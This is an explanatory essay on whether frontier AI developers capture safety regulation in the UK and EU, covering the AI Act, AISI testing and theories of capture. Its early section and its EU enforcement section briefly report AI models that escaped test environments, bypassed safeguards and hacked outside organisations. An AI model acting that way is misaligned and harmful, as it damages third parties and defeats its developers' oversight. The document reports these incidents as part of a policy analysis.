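# Regulatory capture and frontier AI safety in the UK and EU: voluntary commitments or binding rules

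## Who sets safety rules for frontier AI in the UK and the EU

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train these models have helped to write the safety rules that apply to them in Britain and the European Union. In 2026 some of them proposed further rules, including new laws. Critics call this regulatory capture, which roughly means that an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To judge this charge, it helps to know who sets the rules now and who, if anyone, can enforce them.

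### What frontier AI is and whom it can harm

Unlike a conventional software tool, which does one job, a general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and help to plan an experiment. Its makers do not know in advance everything it can do. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time, and newer models soon overtake them. In the autumn of 2026, they included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, rather than one that only builds products on another company's model.

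Most frontier AI developers are based outside the UK and the EU. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. Some of those models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the developer has little control over how people use them after release.

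When a frontier model goes wrong, it can harm people who never chose to use it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. In all of these cases the developer was still testing or training the model, so nobody could have avoided the harm by choosing not to use it.

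Outsiders can bear costs even without a break-in. AFP also reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October, at the site owners' expense, after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

Costs that a producer imposes on outsiders, which economists call externalities, are a standard reason for public rules. A developer that decides alone how much to spend on safety has legal and reputational reasons to consider some of the possible damage, but rarely all of it. EU law reflects this concern in its definition of "systemic risk", which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* and covers foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and society at large.

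The benefits spread widely too. Drawing on OECD estimates, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output over the next decade. The public therefore also loses out when a rule delays a useful model.

### From self-regulation to binding rules

Under self-regulation, the industry writes and enforces its own rules. One example in AI is the safety threshold, the level of risk at which a company undertakes to hold a model back or add safeguards. Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But evidence to the select committee showed that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. So a model that one company regards as unsafe might pass at another,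 and no British public body has the power to overrule either company.

Self-regulation often takes the form of a voluntary commitment, a public promise by a developer that no law obliges it to keep. A government can join a company in announcing such a promise without making it legally binding. In 2026 the White House and some of the leading developers released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, considers it a positive step in many ways.

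Under co-regulation, a law sets the duty and a code drafted with industry explains how to meet it. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is an example. Independent experts prepared it as a voluntary tool, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, worked on it with developers and other interested parties, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

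The EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Article 55(2) of the AI Act, as reprinted by the data-protection firm DATUREX, allows these developers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed the code when Christoph wrote in May 2026. The law still applied to Meta, and the Commission said in its guidelines that non-signatories should expect more requests for information than signatories.

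A binding rule is a legal duty that a public body can enforce with penalties or orders. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, for example, the AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation, and a developer that gives no answer or a misleading one faces a fine. According to Christoph, if the documents leave doubts, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code. It can also require the developer, under Article 93, to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model.

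Voluntary commitments and binding rules overlap. During talks with the Commission, a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them legally binding under Article 93(3) of the AI Act. A binding duty can also depend heavily on what the company reports about itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

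### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

At the start of December 2026, Britain had no statute on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed this on 18 November in a report that called for legislation. The government relied instead on the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a growing sector of firms that check AI systems for others, and regulation "at the point of use", as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put it to Parliament, according to Westminster Brief. This means that rules apply where AI is used rather than where it is trained. On 1 December, the prime minister's office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which it asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It promised to pass a cyber security bill for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but announced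 no bill on the training or release of frontier models.

AISI is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which a developer lets the institute examine a model before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AFP reports that the October budget package included a further £120 million for the institute.

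AISI is not a regulator. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation would change that. The Commons committee warns that, while cooperation is voluntary, a company may still release a model that AISI has not seen, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when AISI judges a model less safe than the company does. If AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, AISI can publish its findings or try to persuade the developer, but it cannot stop the release.

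Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the committee's chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He also confirmed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

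Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision (in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

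This second interruption is weak evidence of capture, since the request came from a foreign government rather than the industry. But it does show how easily the British system can be disrupted. A statute would have given AISI a legal claim on the developers, although it is far from clear that American companies would have honoured it over a request from the White House.

### The European Union: legal duties and a new enforcer

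In the EU, a statute called the AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All of these developers must document their models, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber offence and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The duties apply to American developers because they operate in the European market.

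By early December the Commission had told the press of nothing beyond requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, carries an account by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. A first round of questions went to the largest companies and covered their use of outside experts to test models and their monitoring of models already on the market. A second round asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks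 on its own.)

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Such a case would raise the question of whether the Act's research exemptions apply, because the models broke out during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but the Commission has not yet made that argument publicly.

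Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. The EU's legal powers are much stronger than Britain's, but the difference in practice has so far been smaller. The Commission could fine a developer for failing to reply, but in December it was still assessing replies. AISI had no such power, yet it had examined at least one of the year's most capable models before its public release.

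### Two accusations under one name

People use "capture" for two opposite complaints about how these rules are made. One is that developers keep the rules weak by resisting statutes, offering promises instead, and softening the codes they help draft. The other is that developers seek strict rules to shut out rivals, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits and evaluations that a small competitor could not afford.

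The same proposal can seem too weak to some critics and too burdensome to others. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for binding legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, government authority to block unsafe models and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. The critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* thought it did not go far enough, and one member of Congress wanted an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A small start-up might see the same measures as a barrier to entry.

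Whether either complaint amounts to capture depends on the definition. If capture means any influence by an industry over its own rules, the EU code qualifies, because the AI Office worked with developers on it. A narrower definition requires that the industry's action moved policy away from the public interest. A meeting or a signature is very weak evidence of that, and proving it requires showing what the policy would otherwise have been. A definition that counts both opposing a law and requesting one as capture is too broad to distinguish capture from ordinary lobbying.

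## What regulatory capture means and how to test for it

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler turned a long-standing suspicion, that regulation serves the companies it governs, into a theory. He concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, industries seek regulation and politicians supply it in exchange for votes and money, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly or pollution. On this theory, established companies mostly want protection from competitors, through fixed prices or limits on who may enter the market.

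An industry can win a contest over regulation even though the public is far larger. Suppose a rule costs each of 60 million people £1 a year and brings one industry £60 million. Hardly anyone will spend a week fighting over £1, but the industry can pay full-time staff to defend the rule. Dickinson, drawing on Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, applies this reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

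Stigler's theory gives a reason to expect capture but is less help in recognising it. When the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research in 2006, scholars were using the term in two senses. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy. Neither fits frontier AI well. The narrow sense would rule out capture from the start, because no developer has a monopoly and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to manipulate. The broad sense would count almost all successful lobbying as capture.

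The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offered a more useful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which they edited in 2013. In their account, capture happens when an industry, through its own deliberate action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, either in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it. A single concession does not meet this definition, and neither does a mistake that a regulator makes without industry influence.

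*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader definition by the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that regulated companies favour. This definition leaves out the public interest, so an aviation regulator whose rules prevent crashes would count as captured if the airlines favoured those rules.

### Weak rules and high barriers

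Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the industry has distorted regulation so badly that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it.

The difference between weak and strong capture matters because people often use capture as an argument against regulating. Dickinson, for example, lists it among the dangers of laws written for a specific technology and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the law of fraud. Weak capture does not support that conclusion, since a flawed rule can still be better than none. Strong capture might, but only if the industry has not also shaped the alternative. If companies have blocked a statute that the public needed, the lack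 of a statute is also a result of capture.

The complaint that developers want strict rules to shut out rivals is about entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind. An example would be a licence that costs £20 million per model and does little for safety. The opposite complaint, that developers weaken, delay or prevent rules, is about what Carpenter calls corrosive capture. One measure can involve both kinds. For example, a law that moved duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that build products on them would relieve the developers and burden many smaller companies.

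Entry barriers can attract sincere support. The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory takes its name from American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists backed on moral grounds and bootleggers backed because the bans brought them customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison is a useful warning that an honest campaigner and a self-interested company can want the same law. But their motives do not determine whether the law is good, because a rule can prevent accidents regardless of who asked for it.

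The evidence that technology companies usually seek such barriers is thin. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures rather than tried to build new barriers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about American policy. These experts also worried more about corrosion, and most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this concern applied. One thought a regulatory barrier would hardly matter in a market where training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully,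 a reason that is much weaker now than in early 2024.

### How an industry gains influence without bribes

Few people accuse AI companies of bribery, the crudest way to influence an official. Most other ways are legal, and officials may not notice the influence.

Information can be a means of capture. In 2010 the American legal scholar Wendy Wagner used "information capture" to describe well-resourced participants submitting so much technical material that others cannot keep up. A regulator with ten staff and a thousand pages of test results has to rely on somebody's summary, and a small charity may stop taking part. Companies can also gain an advantage by disclosing too little. Wei and colleagues call this information management, which includes both withholding facts and publishing only flattering ones. Their interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its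 earlier models, and that developers were reluctant to describe their training data.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for the flooding that Wagner describes. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. If companies were gaining control by flooding officials with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than others did. But at equal length, business comments contained less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Citations are only a rough measure of how much technical material officials receive, and companies can also brief them privately. Still, only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the problem of overload,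 whereas nine interviews covered information management. In American AI policy, companies withholding information looks like a larger concern than companies supplying too much.

Cultural capture is harder to observe. James Kwak, a law professor who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's volume, used the idea to explain why financial regulators went easy on banks before the 2008 crisis. Regulators may come to share an industry's assumptions because they see themselves as part of the same group, move in the same social circles, or look up to its leaders. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, but several thought status mattered. One described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said company executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that people who really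 build AI do not fear it.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. An industry can do this with an argument, such as the claim that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or by supplying a ready-made template for regulation. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would apply as its models became more capable, and the White House announced voluntary commitments by several companies. An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. That could be harmful if it crowds out better ideas, but it could also give legislators a tested starting point. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation is often beneficial.

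Staff also move between government and industry, which critics call the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and a former official brings a company contacts and inside knowledge. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This suggests unusual access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft changed the law. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered at the time, though some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

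Companies can also influence regulation through intermediaries. They fund academic research, supply researchers with computing power, sponsor media events and hire the auditors who assess their models. An academic who depends on a developer's computing power may choose research questions that suit the developer, even if they report the results honestly.

According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that could result. This is mainly a warning about entry barriers, but the channels above suggest that corrosion is just as easy. Tran and colleagues point out that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best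 placed to produce. A developer can use that advantage to argue for an expensive test that only it can pass, or to argue that no test is ready. This vulnerability is a reason to look for capture, but it does not show that capture has happened.

### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels, invited additions, and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. The table lists the channels for which the paper reports a clear count.

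| Channel | What the industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials in meetings, at dinners and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences research through money, computing power and posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or releases it selectively | 9 |
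| Status | Benefits from officials' deference to its leaders and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Submits more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays or disrupts the process of making rules or standards | 1 |

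Interviews are a sensible way to study this subject because much influence happens in private, and people who attended the meetings can describe how a company frames a question or what it says when it is not speaking publicly. The study also draws on press reports that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

The counts show which channels experts considered important, but not how often companies used them or whether they worked. Agenda-setting's fifteen mentions might partly reflect its place on the interviewer's list. The sample was small and not random, and interviewees from outside the industry may be readier to see its influence than its employees would be. Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that it was. They also say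 the results may not apply to other countries, so for Britain and the EU the study can only suggest which channels to examine.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups, including lobbying, the revolving door, hype and breaches of existing law, and marked each one they found in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two team members labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances in total, and no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles.

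The study is a helpful catalogue of tactics and the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. The total of 249 is close to useless as a measure of how much capture exists. Birhane and colleagues themselves state that the study does not quantify the extent of capture and cannot establish whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

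The labels also depended heavily on the reader and the source of the article. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' forum but in 3 percent of the Reuters articles. That gap could reflect what the researchers found worth sharing or what Reuters chooses to report, and we can't tell which from the articles.

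Many of the mechanisms do not amount to capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it. Overstating what a product can do is bad behaviour, but it may have no effect on policy. Both could form part of a campaign to capture a regulator, but somebody would have to show the connection.

### The capture test

In a chapter on how to detect capture, Carpenter sets out what an accuser should have to provide. It includes an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, proof that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and proof that the industry acted to bring about the shift. Wei and colleagues use a similar definition, with a harmful outcome and industry influence as its two parts. Adding the requirement of repetition from Carpenter and Moss gives four questions:

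1. What would the public interest have required?
2. Did policy move away from it, towards the industry's interest?
3. Did the industry's action cause the move?
4. Did the pattern persist?

The answer to the first question should come from something that existed before the disputed decision, such as the stated purpose of a law or an independent assessment of costs and benefits. Otherwise a critic can work backwards from an outcome they dislike. A regulator's first draft is a weaker standard, because it can be too strict, too lax or badly written.

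The second question needs a point of comparison, such as an earlier draft or the rule for a similar risk elsewhere. The test requires both harm to the public and benefit to the industry, because harm alone is an ordinary mistake and benefit alone gives little reason for complaint. The test will miss some capture that happens through agenda-setting. When an industry keeps an option from ever being considered, no draft will contain it and there is no visible change to record.

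Causation is usually the hardest part to establish. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. They also report that large computational studies have found, at best, weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Even an agency's acknowledgement of a comment is weak evidence of influence. In a study they describe of 854 American federal rules, about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Better evidence would include the timing of a change, records of meetings, copied wording, and signs of what officials intended to do beforehand. Carpenter and Moss also require intent, but private motives are hard to document, and evidence of deliberate action is usually enough.

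Persistence distinguishes a pattern of decisions favouring one side from a single argument that the other side lost. The evidence may be several decisions that favour the same side, or one decision that remains in place after its harm has become clear. In a new field, it will often be too early to tell.

An invented case shows how to apply the questions. A country passes a law to prevent serious accidents from AI models, and its regulator drafts a rule requiring an outside laboratory to test every powerful model before release. An independent assessment, finished before any company has commented, finds that the tests would catch most dangerous faults at modest cost. Three large developers then meet the regulator and propose to run the tests themselves. The final rule lets them do so.

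The purpose of the law and the independent assessment both support outside testing, which answers the first question. Policy then moved away from outside testing, giving the developers control over the results and depriving the public of an independent check. The regulator's files show that officials were about to approve the original rule, received no new evidence about safety at the meeting, and copied the developers' text into the final version. This is good evidence that the developers caused the change, but a single decision is not enough to establish a pattern.

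Two years later a company's own tests miss a serious fault. The regulator proposes outside testing again, and the developers defeat it in the same way. All four answers now point to capture, and the capture is corrosive because the rule became weaker. It may still be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the companies' own tests could catch some faults that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

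### What can look like capture

If the developers in this story met the regulator ten times and it kept the outside tests, the verdict would be different, because their lobbying would have failed. Lobbying figures therefore show effort and access more than results. A study that Wei and colleagues cite found that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. This is a good reason to watch what happens to the rules, but it does not show whether lobbying changed them.

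Alternatively, the developers might show that the laboratory's method would miss the most dangerous faults. If independent engineers confirm this and the regulator adopts the method the developers suggested, the decision gives the industry what it asked for and also serves the public. This is why Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable. Expertise and self-interest often come together, however. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Officials have some chance of separating the two if they can check the claims elsewhere, but may otherwise adopt both.

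A government may also want what the industry wants. A finance ministry hoping to attract investment, for example, might tell the regulator to drop outside testing before the developers ask. The resulting rule may be bad, but the developers did not cause it. Birhane and colleagues count "government adopting industry framing" as a mechanism of capture, and sometimes they will be right, because the ministry may have taken its view of investment from years of industry campaigning. Showing this requires tracing that history, since ministers have their own reasons to want growth, tax revenue and military strength. If the ministry and the developers both pushed for the change and either could have succeeded alone, the third question has no clear answer and the charge of capture remains unproven.

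Birhane and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for companies that pose as guardians of ethics or safety without meaningful action to support the claim. In the invented case, the developers might publish a safety charter and then ignore it. That would mislead people about their conduct, but it would become part of capture only if officials held back a needed rule because of the charter.

A regulator can also fail because it lacks money or skill. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that technology companies had broken some rules for up to ten years because enforcers neither understood the technology nor had the capacity to act. Such a failure would be evidence of capture if the companies had lobbied to keep the enforcers' budget small, but not if parliament had neglected the budget.

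### The objection that nobody agrees on the public interest

All of this depends on the first question, which critics can reasonably say has no answer because people disagree about what the public interest is. The accusation of capture would then be unfalsifiable, since anyone who dislikes a rule can call it corrosive capture if it is lenient or an entry barrier if it is strict.

This is a fair criticism of how people often use the word. Companies also make accusations of capture, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some that appear to serve the accuser's own interests, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The experts they interviewed also differed on what AI regulation should achieve, naming 14 distinct goals, among them innovation, fairness, privacy and legal certainty.

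But the disagreement has limits, since experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said that regulation should try to prevent harm from AI. Many disputes can also be settled without a complete theory of the public interest. In the invented case, outside testing caught more faults at modest cost, and the developers produced no evidence that their alternative would bring the public cheaper or better models. Someone who cares mostly about innovation and someone who cares mostly about safety could both conclude that the public had lost out.

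Evidence can also defeat a charge of capture. The charge fails at the first question if there is an independent finding that outside tests do not work, and at the third if the ministry ordered the change in a memo written before the meeting. If accusers say in advance what evidence would change their minds, others can check the claim.

The objection is strongest where a rule trades one real public benefit for another. Suppose dropping the outside tests would allow more accidents but bring a valuable medical model to patients six months sooner. The purpose of a law may not settle such a case. The EU AI Act, for instance, aims both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator who ignored either aim would depart from the law, but the text gives no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

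The test can give only a conditional answer for such a trade-off between safety and speed. Policy moved away from the public interest if safety matters much more than speed, but not if speed matters much more. A critic may be right that the regulator struck the wrong balance, but that is a disagreement about policy. Even proof that the developers lobbied for the change would not make it regulatory capture.

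## Does leaving safety to developers entrench their control?

Critics of self-regulation often claim more than that companies are lenient with themselves. They argue that a company which defines safety today gains power over tomorrow's law. The argument has four steps, although few critics set out all of them:

1. Developers hold the models, the data and much of the expertise.
2. Whoever defines the risks and designs the tests decides what counts as safe.
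3. Those definitions become the default for later law.
4. That law favours the firms that wrote the definitions.

"Control" in this argument can mean control over safety decisions or market dominance. A developer can have either without the other. For example, it may judge its own model's safety while facing many competitors. Critics often conflate the two, but there is much better evidence that self-regulation gives developers control over safety decisions than that it protects them from competitors.

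### What developers have that outsiders lack

Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. In a speech to government leaders and AI executives at the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, she blamed the concentration of power on a few companies' accumulation of data, computing power, talent and capital, and on regulators who acted too late (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She also objected to the assumption that larger models are always better. She argued that the pursuit of scale increases demand for things that very few companies control, such as Nvidia's chips and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

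Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun made a similar case later that month in the European Policy Centre's *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*, a version of which first ran in the Guardian. They said smaller companies without these resources were signing one-sided deals with larger ones or being bought by them. Large companies could also use their position in search or cloud computing to lock customers into their AI models. Riekeles and von Thun concluded that the market was prone to "tipping", where an early lead can grow until a handful of firms hold nearly all of the market.

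Some doubted that these advantages were so secure. The Centre for European Reform's *Big Tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* (2024) pointed out that many models learn from public data and that many skilled developers prefer to work for start-ups. The Canadian developer Cohere told the White House in 2025 that the leading models performed about equally well and that more computing power alone would not ensure dominance. Cohere had a commercial reason to say so, but it could point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose recent models had shown how much a developer could achieve with better methods.

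For safety, access to a particular model matters more than market share. Only the developer has the training records, internal test results and unreleased versions of the model. Neither AISI nor a rival with equally good engineers can inspect these without the developer's consent. The vulnerabilities AISI has found show that expertise is less exclusive to developers than this access.

### Who decides what counts as safe

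The choice of which risks to test for determines much of what safety testing can show. If a model passes a developer's test of whether it helps people build weapons, that is little or no evidence that a health insurer can safely use it to decide claims. Kak asked the summit "safety for whom?" and mentioned an elderly person who is denied healthcare coverage. She wanted people to examine AI systems where they are used as well as in a laboratory.

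Riekeles and von Thun thought the summit's emphasis on "frontier" models had already skewed this choice by giving powerful companies a privileged role in the debate. They accused Big Tech of promoting the idea that its exclusive control over AI models was the only way to protect society from major harms. The accusation has some merit, since the companies that make the most advanced models are an obvious source of advice about them. But there are also good reasons to worry about these models that are unrelated to any company's influence. The models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were frontier models, and a government that had ignored the category would have been less prepared.

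Statutes often leave the details to someone else, and whoever fills them in decides what the rule requires. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI for frequently using words such as "robust" and "reliable" without specifying what they mean in practice. If a law requires a "robust" model, one tester might accept one dangerous answer in a thousand attempts, while another might accept only one in a million.

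A regulator, a standards body or a university could choose the number instead of a developer. The claim that test-writers decide what counts as safe is therefore almost true by definition. It is a criticism of developers only where nobody else has the authority to write the test, which was still largely the case in Britain at the end of 2026.

### How a company's test could become the law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how company practice can shape later law. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 idea that companies can use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them. They can avoid the law, for example by encrypting personal data and then arguing that privacy law no longer applies to the data. They can also change the law, by using technology to help them obtain more favourable rules in future. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations,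 the tests that developers run on their models, in this second category.

On one account, companies claim that AI safety tests are rigorous enough to support a voluntary commitment such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but that the science behind them is too young to support a detailed statute. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about a Californian AI safety bill that the science's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science "nascent" the year before and urged governments to help it mature. Companies, governments and universities then fund more research, which makes the voluntary commitments look more authoritative while legislation is delayed.

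The two claims do not contradict each other. A cautious company may have good reason to slow down because of a test that is still too unreliable to justify a fine. But a company that relies on this distinction cannot also say that its voluntary commitments make a law unnecessary, since those commitments depend on the same unreliable tests. Amodei objected to premature detail, and by November 2026 he was proposing binding legislation himself. Yew and Judge describe how testing can displace law but do not measure how often it does, and they do not argue that the tests are necessarily ineffective or the companies insincere.

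The EU AI Act offers a small test of how easily a company's preferences become law. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software, whose code anyone can use and modify. It also wanted the Act to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, and warned that these would make it hard to comply with some of the draft's data requirements. According to Yew and Judge, the final Act exempts open-source systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses, but has no explicit exemption for privacy technologies. The open-source exemption followed Google's request, but that does not establish that the request caused it. The exemption also helps universities and volunteers who publish software for free.

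Once a definition enters the law, it may be hard to remove. Dickinson warns that premature regulation can lock in early designs, and that American agencies avoid updating their rules because the procedure has become slow and legally risky. This supports his case against technology-specific laws, but it also gives critics of self-regulation a reason to worry about the period before a law exists. A legislature in a hurry may copy the thresholds companies are already using, and those thresholds may then last for decades. But legislatures can choose other definitions. The EU's definition of systemic risk, for example, is considerably broader than a list of weapons and hacking tests.

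### Whom the definitions favour

A company that writes its own safety standard has an obvious reason to choose one that suits its business. Kak asked why developers would change their products in ways that might conflict with their profits. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance to customers in 2023 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". The policy therefore placed little burden on the company's existing business when it was introduced, but it was not necessarily too weak, because the models of 2023 may not have needed stronger safeguards.

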